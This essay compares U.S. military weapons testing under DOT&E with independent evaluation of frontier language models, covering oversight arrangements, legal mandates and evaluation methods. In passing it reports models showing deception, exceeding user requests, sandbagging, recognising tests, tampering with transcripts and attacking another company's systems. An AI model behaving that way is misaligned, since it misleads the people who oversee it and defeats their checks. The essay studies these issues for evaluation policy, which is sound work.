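6. The Pentagon may then decide whether to go beyond low-rate initial production, the small early run that supplies weapons for testing and gets the factory going.

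The director can hold up a test by refusing to approve a weak plan, and full production cannot begin without the test. This gives the office a good deal of influence over how realistic the test is. But once the report has reached Congress, this section gives the director no further power. The Secretary may approve full production the next day, even if the director concluded that the weapon does not work.

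The Pentagon can also send a weapon into use before the final production decision. The director must then report as soon as practicable, which may be after troops have started using it.

The budget of the weapon being tested pays for the tests, so its managers have a reason to want a small test. The director must approve the funding, which limits how much they can shrink it. Managers also can't replace field testing with simulation, because an assessment based only on modeling, simulation or program documents does not count as the required operational test.

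The other section, *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* in the U.S. Code, protects the director's position. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent and can remove the director, but must tell both houses of Congress why. The director may see any Pentagon record that the job requires, send observers to any operational test and take concerns directly to the Secretary without anyone's approval. The director can advise on developmental testing but cannot be responsible for it, and so doesn't judge the office's own earlier work. Each January the office reports to Congress on the year's testing and must provide an unclassified version if the report is classified.

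### A bad report on the Osprey

The Navy's test agency ran the operational evaluation of the V-22 Osprey, a Marine Corps aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and tilts its rotors forward to fly like an airplane. During the evaluation, an Osprey crashed in Arizona and killed all 19 Marines on board. The agency still judged the aircraft effective, and suitable for use from land. DOT&E's director, Philip Coyle, considered the same evaluation and reported in November 2000 that the Osprey was effective but not suitable, largely because it was unreliable and hard to maintain.

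On December 11, when the Pentagon was about to decide on full production, another Osprey crashed in North Carolina, killing four Marines. The Pentagon grounded the fleet and postponed the decision, but kept buying Ospreys at a low rate. Engineers reworked the hydraulic lines and flight-control software, and the aircraft flew again in 2002. After a second evaluation in 2005, DOT&E found it both effective and suitable, and the Pentagon approved full production that September.

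Coyle could not have stopped the program. Nobody can tell whether the report alone would have delayed production, because the second crash came within weeks of it. But the Navy's own testers had reached a more favorable verdict, and without a second office, Congress would have seen only theirs.

### The cuts of 2025

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop any work that was redundant or not required by law. The order cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. The Pentagon argued that the office duplicated work and slowed the delivery of weapons. Each service already had its own test agency, and DOT&E added another round of plans, approvals and reports.

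Ten years earlier, GAO had looked into the complaint about delay. Its 2015 review, *DOD Operational Testing*, found few significant disputes between DOT&E and the services, and only limited increases in cost and schedule. Programs often fall behind just after a test, which makes the complaint easy to believe, but the test may only have revealed a fault that the engineers would have had to repair anyway. The Osprey, for example, would have needed new hydraulic lines even without a test report. Skipping a test can also cause delays later, as it did with the F/A-18.

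Approvals and reports do take time, though, and some of DOT&E's may have been unnecessary. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) acknowledges that the reorganization streamlined some processes, but it also found that the office had lost much of its capacity to oversee tests. In 2025 DOT&E had 173 weapon programs on its oversight list, almost four for each of the 46 people the order allowed.

The officers who follow individual programs told GAO that they had received more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. A ship specialist might have to judge a satellite's test plan. The officers also warned of a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. Work on a support contract stopped, which disrupted access to test data for about two months. The office also lost some of the secure rooms its staff need for classified programs.

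The people warning about undocumented shortcomings have an interest in a larger office, and they are describing a risk, not a weapon that has already failed. The risk would also be slow to show up. If an overworked officer approves a test with no night runs, the report will contain no bad night results, and the weapon will look better than it would have under a stricter plan.

The same officers worried that the services could avoid some tests by using a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition. Congress might therefore need to decide whether DOT&E must oversee such programs, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

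Congress had already pushed back in part with a law of December 2025 that requires the Secretary to request enough money for the director to do the job. The law also bars the Secretary from shrinking seven test programs before September 30, 2027, unless Congress first gets a plan and 30 days to consider it, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. But it also added a duty to run operational testing in a way that supports the acquisition system's objectives, and a Secretary in a hurry could cite that duty to oppose a demanding test.

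The director kept nearly all of the office's legal powers through the cuts, but the office lost the staff who read test plans closely enough to know when to refuse one.

### Who tests frontier models

A developer of frontier models chooses most of its own tests, runs them and writes the system card. Outsiders took part mostly by invitation, and by late 2026 there were several kinds.

The UK AI Security Institute publishes in its own name. On August 4, 2026, it reported on its cybersecurity test of Claude Mythos 5, even though the incident was awkward for both the institute and Anthropic. In October it published another report on the same day that Anthropic published its own analysis. But the institute depends on developers to give it their models, and it cannot stop a release.

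The American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. DOT&E's director also answers to a political appointee, but federal law specifies which officials the director is independent of and guarantees that Congress gets the director's reports.

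A White House order asks AI companies to let the government preview powerful models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the testing framework is voluntary and concerns models' hacking abilities. The administration completed the framework in August but did not release it to the public, CBS News later reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the tests are demanding or what happens to a model that does badly. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs purely on institutional faith, without evidence that others can verify.

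METR has come closest to working inside the companies. In February and March 2026 it ran a pilot study of the risk from misaligned agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff members would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

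OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication delays.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison. A bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change, while Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the people it examines. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might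 have to withdraw from an audit.

These ties have not kept METR from publishing criticism. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. But a company that METR offends badly enough may withdraw the access that makes METR's reports worth reading, and readers can't tell whether METR would have been harsher without that risk. The law guarantees DOT&E's director access, even after a harsh report.

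### What the law requires

Neither California nor New York has a law like section 4171 that makes a developer wait for an outside report before releasing a model. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess a new model. A developer can comply by disclosing that none did. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports and doesn't require outside testing.

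The European Union goes further in its AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests. Developers may run these evaluations themselves, but those that sign the accompanying code of practice also agree to bring in independent evaluators unless an exception applies, such as when the model is sufficiently similar to one already shown to be safe.

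The act also allows the European Commission to evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. That is more power than DOT&E has over a weapon, but the Commission would normally use it after release. By then a model may have millions of users, whereas a weapon that fails its operational test has been used mainly by testers.

### Two verdicts in the autumn of 2026

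On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company had described the model as state of the art in software engineering, cybersecurity and several other fields. But Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

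OpenAI's own staff judged the results, and its own leaders acted on them. They gave up a finished product because of a bad result, which critics often doubt a company will do. In one respect this was a stronger outcome than DOT&E can bring about, because the leaders who received the results also controlled the release. But they could also have released the model, since nobody outside OpenAI had to approve it. The public knows about the bad result because the company held the model back and journalists asked why. If OpenAI had released it with a reassuring system card, outsiders would have had much less information.

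Outsiders reviewed a decision that Anthropic had already made. The company had argued in its August risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed on balance, but for a different reason. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

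The difference matters because models become more capable, and if one model is safe because it cannot yet do great harm, the next may not be. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to suspect that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

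This review came from an older and looser arrangement than the one with the six embedded staff. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it, so the public could read the criticism only with the company's permission. Anthropic cut nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks.

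Two weeks later METR published a closer look, this time at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk had been low, but said it was plausible that the models had already crossed the company's threshold for an early warning. The reviewers had extensive private data and could state their main conclusions freely. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that they had found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

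METR was allowed to disclose that the cuts had been made and whether they mattered, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. That is better than silent editing, but readers still have to take much of the argument on trust, as they do with a classified weapons report. Members of Congress can read the classified version of DOT&E's reports, but no comparable body has a right to see the uncut version of METR's report.

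These reviews differ from DOT&E's even more in timing than in secrecy. A DOT&E report has to arrive before the decision on full production. The risk report covered models as of July 15, and METR's two reviews of it appeared 97 and 113 days later, so they could only influence later decisions.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may request an outside review of the company's risk report, but Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that it had not done so for the August one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also relays a complaint by the critic Nathan Calvin that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not provide enough assurance about the risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A company may have good reasons to want that flexibility,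 but the change means that an unfavorable review commits Anthropic to less than before.

The table compares the two arrangements on five points.

| | Major weapons | Frontier models, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses the tests** | The service's test agency, with a plan that DOT&E must approve | Mostly the developer; outsiders choose within the access and scope they have agreed |
| **Access** | DOT&E has a legal right to any Pentagon record it needs | By agreement; close to an employee's for METR at Anthropic, less for many others |
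| **Funding** | The weapon's budget pays for the test, and Congress funds DOT&E | Developers pay for their own tests, and governments for their institutes; METR has relied on donations |
| **Freedom to publish** | Congress gets the full report unaltered; the public gets unclassified versions | The UK institute publishes its own reports; embedded evaluators publish with redactions |
| **Power over release** | DOT&E can block a test and hold up the production decision until it reports, but has no veto | The developer decides; the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |

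METR's staff at Anthropic may see as much of what they need as a DOT&E officer does, and perhaps more than an officer who has four programs to follow. The big difference is that DOT&E's rights are set by law and don't depend on the goodwill of the people it judges. A Secretary can cut the office's resources, as Hegseth's order showed, but only Congress can change that law.

### Is the science good enough for certification?

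Many evaluators think, with good evidence, that the methods are too immature for anyone to certify a frontier model as safe. Bloomfield and Rushby found no theory that justifies the step from AI test results to confidence in use. Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, and METR doubts that Anthropic's methods would catch a higher risk. A certificate based on such tests could make things worse. Customers would take it as proof of safety, developers would train their models to pass, and regulators might keep requiring the same tests long after they stopped being informative.

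Others reply that independence matters most when methods are weak, because people tend to interpret ambiguous evidence in ways that suit them. Two people who measure how far a missile flew will get nearly the same figure, whoever pays them. But much of the evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and the company's own researchers were quite uncertain how to combine it.

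A simple calculation supports the reply. Suppose there are five defensible ways to analyze a dangerous model, each with a 20 percent chance of making it look safe, and their errors are independent. If the developer may pick the most reassuring analysis, the chance that the model looks safe is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 percent

If an outsider fixes one analysis in advance, the chance of a false "safe" is 20 percent, compared with about 67 percent if the developer chooses. With a method that is wrong only 1 percent of the time, the chance is about 1 percent if an outsider fixes the analysis and 5 percent if the developer chooses. Taking the choice away from the developer therefore reduces the risk by 47 percentage points when the method is poor, but by only 4 when it is good.

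The same numbers also support the case against certification, because the outsider would still pass one dangerous model in five. Independence removes the bias in choosing an analysis but doesn't improve the analysis itself. Outsiders can also be biased. For example, an organization whose donors worry about AI may be inclined to see danger.

The two views conflict only if an outside verdict has to be a certificate, and DOT&E's reports are not certificates. The director first judges whether the test was adequate, and an evaluator can judge that while the science is still poor. METR did so in February, when it found that Anthropic's evidence did not support the company's conclusion. It could do so without knowing how dangerous the models were.

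A developer could therefore publish an outside opinion on the adequacy of its tests before each major release, and leave the harder question of overall risk for later. A company that releases several models a year would find it hard to fit a 97-day wait into its schedule, but judging a test plan takes less time than judging a model, and evaluators could start while the model was still in training. The evaluators would need enough staff who understand the tests. DOT&E's officers, who have a legal right to refuse a bad plan, told GAO that they now have to judge programs they don't know well.

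## Where do the older methods not fit language models?

DOT&E's manual on AI, issued on December 9, 2024, does not apply to "reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI". This excludes language models, which are generative and which developers train partly by reinforcement learning. For now the manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labeled, such as photographs marked "truck" or "no truck". DoD promises to update it when test procedures for the excluded types mature.

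The exclusion is the best evidence that AI companies did not ignore testing methods that were ready to use. OpenAI had published a hazard analysis of its Codex model three years before the exclusion, and in late 2024 the Pentagon's most experienced test office considered its procedures too immature for such models.

The Pentagon had not revised the manual by July 2026. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, included changes to other manuals as late as July 10 but none to this one. Meanwhile, the military was using language models widely. The Pentagon's generative AI portal had almost 1.7 million users that month (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that Central Command used Claude in Operation Epic Fury through a platform made by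 the software company Palantir.

The cuts at DOT&E may have delayed a revision of the manual. Douglas Schmidt, who approved the manual as director, and Nickolas Guertin, another former director, say the office lost 80 percent of its resources. In *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (2025), they warn that removing human testers before reliable automated tools exist could leave the military with neither.

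The exclusion is only limited evidence that the older methods don't fit language models. The military services have to follow the manual, so DOT&E had good reason to leave out anything unsettled. A company could already apply some of the manual's rules to a chatbot, such as keeping one test set away from the developers.

### Doubts among the older testers

A National Academies committee found in 2023 that the Air Force had not yet acquired modern AI through its standard process for major programs, and that the Air Force's AI projects had improvised their tests. The committee also found no metrics for how a large model's errors, such as invented facts, affect the various products built on the model.

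The committee also had trouble with the more basic question of what requirements to test an AI model against. Project Maven, a Pentagon program that finds objects in drone video, had no formal requirements for how well its models should perform. According to the National Academies, users accepted a model mainly when they and the Maven team agreed that it did well enough under operational conditions, compared with existing methods. The committee thought AI did not fit the Pentagon's testing routes for hardware or software, although it was closer to software.

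Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said in April 2025 that nobody in the world was better at testing than the American military services, but that the Pentagon "is not well postured yet" to test AI. He was concerned about speed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. The services used to upgrade large software systems every couple of years, which left time for several stages of testing, but AI may need updates within hours or days. If a test and its report take 90 days and the developer updates the model every week, the developer will have updated the model 12 times before the report arrives.

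Shanahan was speaking at the launch of *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report advises the Pentagon to turn principles such as "equitability" into something testers can measure, to give testers and contractors shared simulation tools, and to reconsider safety rules written for aircraft with people on board. Its author, Josh Wallin, described a dogfighting program that DARPA moved from a simulator to a real plane. The test pilots switched it off because of the novel maneuvers that had excited its developers in simulation.

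These critics were mostly discussing drones, image recognition and fast-changing software, so their arguments are only indirect evidence about language models. They also want to keep much of the older practice. The National Academies committee wrote that the basic principles of systems engineering apply equally to AI. Shanahan (2025), in *The Need for A Lifecycle Approach to AI-Enhanced Autonomy*, calls for independent red-teaming and for testing the whole system in conditions as close as possible to its mission.

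Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directs a robotics center at George Mason University, strongly advised against putting generative AI inside a weapon, especially after the cuts to the government's test office, according to AFCEA's *Industry and Academia Emphasize Vital Role of T&E*.

### Failures between the test points

The most technical argument comes from the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which explains why design of experiments can mislead a team testing a learned model.

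A planned experiment covers a few chosen conditions, and engineers estimate the rest by interpolation. These estimates can be wrong for a neural network, which can respond very differently to two nearly identical pictures. If a camera system finds 96 percent of trucks at 100 meters and 94 percent at 200, interpolation gives about 95 percent at 150. That is reasonable if performance depends only on how blurred the trucks look, but the system might miss most trucks at 150 meters when the light falls a certain way. The guidebook warns that planned experiments therefore tend to make learned systems look more predictable than they are and to miss their worst behavior. Covering arrays, like the 16 chatbot tests that included every pair of conditions, may not be enough to find it either.

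Physical systems have sudden changes too, but engineers usually know where to look for them. An aircraft behaves differently near the speed of sound, and a two-way voice link becomes much less usable as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. For most learned models, no theory predicts where similar changes will occur.

The guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. A planned experiment may still suit the average, but for the worst case, testers need a search in which each result helps choose the next test. The Johns Hopkins engineers built such a search for underwater vehicles, and red-teamers do something similar with chatbots, so this limitation applies to particular older methods, not to all testing of autonomous systems.

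Generative models add another difficulty because people use them for tasks that their developers never trained them to do. The Department of Defense notes that ChatGPT's ability to write computer programs somewhat surprised its developers. A tester has to find out how well the model does the intended task and what else it can do. The guidebook describes the testing of generative AI as "still in its infancy" and leaves a fuller treatment to future editions.

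### Proving that a model cannot do something

An acceptance test checks whether a system can do at least what the buyer requires. If the Army wants a truck that completes its route 95 percent of the time, testers run it on the route and count how often it finishes. The result doesn't depend on whether a skilled mechanic could make the truck go twice as far.

A dangerous-capability evaluation often has to support the opposite kind of claim, that a model cannot do something, no matter who uses it. One success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure may mean only that the testers did not try hard enough. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's full ability.

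Suppose evaluators build 40 small practice networks to test whether a model can break into them. One team describes each network in writing and asks the model for all the necessary commands in one reply. Another team gives the same model a terminal, where it can run a command, see what happens and correct its mistakes. The results below use invented figures.

| Set-up | Networks broken into, out of 40 |
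|---|---|
| One written reply, no tools | 0 |
| Terminal, one try at each network | 6 |
| Terminal, ten tries at each network | 18 |

After the first test, the rule of three would put the model's success rate below about 7 percent. If the team had tested 4,000 networks in the same way and the model had failed on every one, the limit would have been below 0.1 percent. That limit would have been far too low for a model with a terminal, although correct for one that couldn't see the results of its commands. More trials reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but they don't measure what the model would do with better tools.

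Better prompting has overturned published comparisons. In December 2023, Google announced that its new model, Gemini Ultra, had beaten OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. Within days, Microsoft put GPT-4 narrowly ahead with a new prompting method, which showed that GPT-4 had already been capable of the higher score when Google made its comparison.

Missile testers can use physics to check a claim that a missile cannot fly beyond a certain distance, since its fuel and weight limit its range. Aircraft engineers rely on detailed knowledge of the design when they have to show that certain things will not happen. Language-model evaluators have neither kind of check. A model might also deliberately underperform, which evaluators call sandbagging.

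Computer security is an exception among the older fields, because a company that hires people to break into its network learns much more if they succeed than if they fail. Language-model evaluators therefore did not have to discover this problem for themselves, but it was largely absent from the acceptance tests in which the Pentagon specialized.

The problem also affects judgments about risk. METR agreed that Anthropic's models posed little risk, mainly because of what the models could not yet do. This reasoning is only as reliable as the efforts to find out what the models can do.

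### Methods built for language models

Evaluators have developed routines for elicitation. They may give the model tools, allow it many tries, and switch off its safeguards so that they don't mistake a refusal for inability. Some also train the model further on similar tasks. A careful report lists everything the team tried so that readers can judge whether a determined attacker would do more.

The weakness is that nobody knows when to stop testing, though a score that is still rising suggests it is too early. If a team breaks into 10 networks in its first week, 14 in its second and 18 in its third, it has no grounds for calling 18 the maximum. Even a score that has levelled off may rise after release, when thousands of users try things the team did not think of.

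A second method grades agent tasks by **human completion time**. METR and other evaluators time skilled people on each task, then estimate the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. A common way to do this resembles the model that NIST applied to benchmarks, with task length as the measure of difficulty:

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *β* · (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)

*P* is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the model's time horizon (the value of *t* at which *P* is 50 percent), and *β* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is easier to understand than a benchmark score because a manager knows what two hours of work looks like.

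The horizon is also easy to misread. If a model has a horizon of two hours and *β* is 0.7, it would succeed on about 89 percent of 15-minute tasks, but it would reach 99 percent only on tasks of little more than a minute. The measured time also depends on who does the task, since a programmer who knows the code may finish much sooner than one who has never seen it. Long tasks are expensive to time. If three people each do 50 tasks that take 40 hours each, the evaluator must pay for 6,000 hours of skilled work. Evaluators also tend to choose tasks that a program can score, but much real work has no clear right answer.

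For open-ended work, evaluators often use **model graders**, which are language models that read the transcript and a written scoring guide, then return a score or a verdict. This makes it practical to judge thousands of conversations, but a grader can make the same mistakes as the model it is judging, or score an answer higher because it is long and confident. People confirmed only a small share of the failures that the Oregon State researchers' AI judges had flagged.

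When a behavior is rare, most of the transcripts a grader flags can be false alarms, even if the grader is good. Suppose 1 in 1,000 transcripts contains a lie, and the grader correctly labels 99 percent of both the honest and the dishonest ones. Among a million transcripts, it will catch 990 of the 1,000 lies but also flag 9,990 honest transcripts. Only 9 percent of its flags will be correct, so evaluators need a second check before they report a rate.

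The fourth method is **reading transcripts on a large scale**. Missile engineers have long studied instrument records, which may show that a fin moved but not explain in plain English why the guidance software moved it. A language-model agent often writes out its reasoning before it acts, and another model can search millions of these transcripts. Investigators used them to work out why OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

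A model's written reasoning may leave out what led to an action. A search of the transcripts can also be incomplete, as Anthropic's first search for break-ins was, and agents may tamper with their own transcripts.

### What the Pentagon borrowed

The Pentagon began adopting these methods for evaluating language models before its manual excluded such models. In February 2024, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) hired Scale AI for a year to produce a framework for testing language models. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the work would include test sets for military tasks, such as organizing the findings of after-action reports.

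In a DOT&E-sponsored study that September, *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness*, Freeman, Adams and colleagues (2024) designed a common framework for running tests, known as a harness, and tried it on radio-signal classifiers and language models. Building a harness for ordinary classifiers was fairly straightforward, but language models needed more research on metrics, datasets and how to weigh results from tasks with competing goals. Freeman and colleagues advised the Pentagon to keep private test sets for language models, because developers will probably train on anything public. Three months later, the manual set a similar rule for other kinds of AI, so the older practice fitted language models well on this point.

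Two days after the manual took effect, the CDAO released guidance for the models the manual had left out. CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) describes a guide that helps a project leader decide whether to use generative AI, and 33 additional tools for dealing with its risks. The toolkit is a technical resource for project teams and does not replace an operational test.

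The CDAO also tried red-teaming with the people who might use the models. Fox reports in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* that more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts compared three language models for use in military medicine. They found hundreds of possible vulnerabilities, including demographic bias, according to DefenseScoop (2025). The Pentagon disclosed little else about the vulnerabilities, so outsiders can't tell how many were serious. The exercise combined a language-model method with operational testing's old rule that typical users should try the system.

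In December 2025, Congress ordered the Pentagon to develop a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The law requires assessments of major AI systems by 2028. The CDAO, which leads the work, may have trouble staffing it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, found that the office faced workforce and collaboration problems in its existing work on responsible AI.

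The clearest borrowing came in March 2026, when the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for an "evaluation harness" that could test any vendor's AI against the government's own criteria. The request, called MYSTIC DEPOT, includes automated red-teaming and benchmarks that are hard to game, both familiar to language-model evaluators (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness' to standardize testing*, 2026).

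The agencies also require the harness to work on classified networks, simulate poor connections, and let experts compare how people do a job alone, how the AI does it alone, and how they do it together. This comparison comes from operational testing, and it needs more than a benchmark score for the model alone.

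## Why did the two communities stay separate?

Computer-vision researchers and Army testers exchanged ideas at Gaithersburg in 1992, and in 2026 the Pentagon asked for a tool that combines both traditions. In between, the people who test weapons and vehicles had little to do with the people who test language models. There are many possible explanations for this separation, but few have good evidence behind them.

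### How separate were they?

The closest thing to a map of the field comes from Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025), in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*. They collected more than 125 papers on testing AI systems of any kind and labeled each one on 11 dimensions. Some dimensions concern the goal, such as whether the evaluators wanted an average score or the worst case. Others concern the method or the evaluators' culture, including their discipline and whether they wanted to compare systems or gain assurance about one. The more labels two papers share, the closer together they are:

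distance = 1 − (labels that both papers have) / (labels that either paper has)

If two papers each have four labels and share three, they have five different labels in total, so the distance between them is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. A program turned these distances into a flat map, where the papers formed clusters corresponding to six traditions.

| Tradition | Papers | Typical aim |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | 72 | Compare systems on the same tasks |
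| Exploratory | 18 | Test a hypothesis about how a system behaves |
| Construct-oriented | 15 | Measure an underlying ability, as psychologists do |
| Evals | 13 | Find dangerous abilities or harmful behavior, often by red-teaming |
| Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) | 10 | Show that a system stays within defined limits |
| Real-world impact | 4 | Measure what changes when people use a system |

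The counts total 132 because a few papers belong to more than one tradition. The TEVV papers mostly dealt with self-driving cars and other systems that act in an environment, and the evals papers almost entirely with language models. Evaluators often combined benchmarking with evals but seldom mixed other traditions.

The survey is weaker evidence of separation than it appears from the map. Burden and colleagues picked the papers themselves, favoring recent and varied work, so the counts don't show how common each tradition is. They also chose the labels and sorted the papers into traditions. Since the labels include discipline and motive, papers by control engineers and papers by red-teamers would appear in different places on the map even if the two groups worked closely together. The TEVV group also comes mainly from research on software verification and control. Pentagon test agencies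 seldom publish their work as research papers, so the survey could easily miss it.

A study of co-authorship would provide more direct evidence, but the best one covers a neighboring divide, between AI safety and AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analyzed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields. None of the conferences specializes in robotics, defense testing or systems engineering, so the figure doesn't measure contact with those fields.

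An older survey, *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?* (Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues, 2021), did include safety engineers. It covered safety, software and machine-learning publications from 2015 to 2020 and found 140 relevant papers. It concluded that machine-learning and software researchers tended to ignore the effect of machine learning on safety. Its own table supports this less clearly, listing 19 papers on the safety of systems with learned parts in machine-learning venues and 15 in safety venues. Nineteen is very few for conferences that publish thousands of papers, but safety engineers weren't writing much about the subject either. The survey also added two vehicle conferences, and found no such paper at one of them in six years. The gap was therefore partly within vehicle research, and it had begun to narrow by 2020.

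*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) goes further and describes AI safety research as a natural extension of older safety practice. Its review of 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers found a good deal of work on controlling agents within fixed limits, which resembles control engineering, and on coping with noisy data, which resembles reliability engineering. But two groups can work on similar problems without reading each other's work. The review also left out online forums and most papers that were not peer-reviewed, where much frontier evaluation first appears.

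Together, the studies indicate that the two literatures are separate, with some exchange between them. They don't show how many evaluators of language models had heard of the older methods.

### Did AI researchers know about the older methods?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) laid out five technical problems that shaped early research in AI safety. It also briefly discussed researchers who study the safety of machines that act in the physical world. It praised their "impressive and successful effort" to verify the federal aircraft collision avoidance system mathematically, but added that such work had not focused much on modern machine learning, "where formal verification is often not feasible".

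This is a documented and fair reason for setting aside formal verification, which means proving that a system meets a specification. But the objection applies only to proofs, which were just part of what the older field had to offer. Testers can have soldiers carry a missile through a field before firing it without proving anything about the missile. The objection also doesn't apply to hazard analysis, blind trials or independent test agencies.

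The passage also complicates the most common explanation, that one community tests machines with bodies and the other tests text. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* used a cleaning robot as its running example, yet it took little from the people who tested physical machines. Burden and colleagues think each tradition grew out of particular developments, and that evals largely began as a response to the risks of language models. That fits the timing, since language models came later, but working with text did not stop researchers who tried to apply the older methods. Khlaaf and colleagues adapted hazard analysis to a program-writing model in 2022, and STELLAR's developers later built a chatbot tester on a framework for automated driving.

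Terminology may also have kept the two communities apart, since machine-learning researchers and engineers use "validation" for different things. Burden and colleagues give another example, "capability evaluation". A developer or regulator may use the term for testing whether a model is safe to release, while a company that wants to buy the model uses it for testing whether the model can do a particular job.

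The word "safety" is harder to translate between the two communities. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) contrasts its dominant meaning in AI research with its meaning in system safety, a discipline associated with the engineer Nancy Leveson that covers organizations and operators as well as technology. Some philosophers doubt that the two fields should merge. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that defining AI safety as a branch of safety engineering would exclude many projects that aim to prevent harm from AI but don't use engineering methods.

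But an explanation of the engineers' terms was available by 2016. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) explained verification as "Did I build the system right?" and validity as "Did I build the right system?", which is the engineers' distinction. It also cited two DARPA programs on highly secure software and called the theory of cyberphysical systems (computers that control physical machines) highly relevant. More than 8,000 people signed the open letter that accompanied these priorities. Confusion over words may have made the separation worse, but it could just as well have resulted from the two groups seldom talking.

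### No buyer and no law

One possible explanation is that language-model evaluators skipped the older methods because those methods start from requirements, and nobody had written requirements for language models. An army that orders a truck can say what it is for, but a company that releases a chatbot often learns its uses from customers. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that this openness makes it hard to define what to measure, so evaluators end up with vague targets such as "general intelligence".

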